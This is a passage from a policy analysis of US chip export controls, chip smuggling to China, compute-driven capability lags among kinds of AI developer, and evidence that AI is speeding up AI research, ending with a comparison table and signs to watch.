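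In Rhodium's view, neither policy makes sense unless the smuggling routes are closed, and smuggling may exceed earlier estimates. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be about 1.1 million H100e. This is well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 up to the end of 2025 but within its range. Added to China's legal supply in early 2026, that many chips would shorten the average Chinese developer's lag by 1.7 months rather than one.

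### A short window or a push towards self-reliance

Whether those months justify tighter controls depends on when the lead matters most. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time, because they expect full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, to arrive soon and think a compute lead would matter most just before it. They add that American laboratories can slow down for safety only if China does too.

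The other side, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress. It argues that tighter controls push China to make its own chips, and that selling to China would keep the country dependent on American ones.

Chinese analysts partly agree with Huang. Tao (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that Chinese companies that had planned to run models on H200s now have to change their plans. A telecom analyst, Ma Jihua, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed the move to domestic chips. But this concerns serving models to users. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and pointed to the cost of large training clusters.

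Memory and manufacturing limit Chinese chipmakers more than a lack of customers does, which weakens Huang's argument. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing output through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, it would reach about 11 per cent. Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese versions will arrive before 2030.

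Beijing has also pursued self-reliance when American chips were available. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, and Rhodium expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance. Looser export rules may therefore give China more compute without making it more dependent on American chips.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the strongest case for Huang, in which strict controls make Chinese production grow fast and transactional ones leave it slow. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either policy. Self-reliance would have cancelled the gain from strict controls by then, but not reversed it, and the American lead in 2027 would still have been larger under strict controls. That could change in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, or in the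 late 2030s if the United States also restricted equipment and components. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came that late.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts the controls for different reasons, arguing that smuggling undermines them, that developers such as DeepSeek can make up for missing chips with better algorithms, and that countries also compete over how widely they use AI. The point about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because once DeepSeek publishes a better algorithm, American laboratories can use it on more chips, and the compute ratio stays the same. Better algorithms would weaken the controls only if Chinese laboratories kept finding improvements that American ones couldn't copy. Chatham House wants to keep the controls but add others, including checks on who uses advanced models through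 the cloud.

### When AI does the research

The lag formula assumes that leader and follower use the same algorithms. That assumption fails if the leader's models speed up its research. A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce a better model from the same chips, and the cycle repeats. A developer with more chips can run more copies of its model and test more of their ideas. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, tenfold more compute would let the United States run ten times as many AI workers.

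Suppose that every developer's compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve threefold a year. Suppose also that AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress at the leader alone, so its algorithms improve ninefold a year. The leader's effective compute now grows 45-fold a year, while the follower's grows 15-fold. If the leader has six times the follower's compute, the follower's lag stays at eight months until it reaches the level the leader had when the speed-up began. After that, the lag grows by about three and a half months a year, reaching 16 months in the third year of the speed-up.

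If the follower gets the same speed-up, by using its own models or copying the leader's results, the lag falls to under six months. But more progress happens each month, so the two developers' models could differ as much as before. A compute lead therefore compounds only if the leader speeds up more than the follower.

The best evidence that AI speeds up research comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR examined unreleased models, training compute and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

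The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. The acceleration is also hard to see in public models alone. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that released models could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise steady progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

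An acceleration could also end. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that AI could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that AI has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that the figure is rising.

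A leader can gain from the loop well before it sustains itself. If each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, a developer whose model is ten points better is about 2.4 times as productive (1.09¹⁰) as a follower that can use only its own model. Its lead in progress would be smaller. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double, because experiments still need chips. That limit also favours whoever has the most chips. In an extreme case modelled by the AI Futures Project, AI multiplies the supply of top researchers a thousandfold, but progress speeds up only 25-fold.

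No outsider has measured research speed inside a Chinese laboratory in the same way. METR's results show that the loop has begun at one leader, but not that the leader gains more from it than its followers do. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the gains from this loop perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays the same.

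The loop also affects how much the American lead would shrink if American laboratories slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and what comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. The larger the American share, the more a slowdown in the United States would slow China, and the less the lead would shrink. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to stop.

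### The four kinds of developer compared

The table collects the figures for each kind of developer. The barred developer's lag was measured. The other lags are much less certain because they come mostly from the formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

| | Fully licensed | Barred | In a sanctioned state | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | About 2 million H100e (Anthropic) | About 240,000 H100e, if one developer has a tenth of China's legal supply | Sber's budget for one model would rent about 3,000 H100e for a year | 2,000 smuggled chips for a private group; 10,000 to 100,000 H100e in a hidden state facility |
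| Capital | $81 billion share offering and $81 billion of annualised revenue (Anthropic) | $23 billion raised in 2026 (DeepSeek) | State budget, or theft ($6.3 billion in North Korea's case) | State budget, or perhaps $1 billion a year from a very rich backer |
| Talent | Hires worldwide at nearly $600,000 a head | Hires openly, mostly researchers trained at home | Own scientists, few foreign recruits | A state could hide a few hundred people; any member of a private group might inform |
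| Data | Public web, bought archives, many users' records | The same with fewer users, plus distillation | Public web, open-weight models as teachers | The same, without users' records |
| Compliance cost | Under a month; 1 to 5 months more with a US wait | Weeks for registration at home | Probably little | None until someone finds the project |
| Lag of its own models | None | 5 to 8 months | About 12 months by Sber's account, 28 to 30 by the formula | 13 to 31 months |
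| Lag of the best model it can download | Not relevant | Often builds that model itself | 4 to 10 months | 4 to 10 months |

Only the barred developer's own models come close to the leader's. Sanctioned states and covert projects are further behind in almost every row of the table, but they can avoid most of those disadvantages by downloading a model.

### Signs to watch

- The lag on private tests, which developers can't tune their models for. On the ECI, a Chinese lag that stayed under four months, the smallest that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, despite the limits on renting chips would be strong evidence against the value of supplier approval.
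- Huawei's output of AI chips. If it passed 11 per cent of Nvidia's computing output by 2028, Chinese production would be beating even Epoch AI's case for large-scale smuggling.
- Server trade through South-East Asia. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan says it ships there, and the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia jumped in 2026, which Nanos and colleagues read as a sign of AI chips. A sharp fall after the November rule would suggest that the rule is working.
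- A Chinese decision to pool compute in one national project, which could halve the lag without a single new chip.
- Whether Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of their next flagship models. If they stop, the lag of everyone who relies on downloads will grow by a month every month until somebody else publishes a better model.
- A measurement like METR's at a second laboratory, ideally a follower. If only the leaders were speeding up, the lag formula would understate their future lead.
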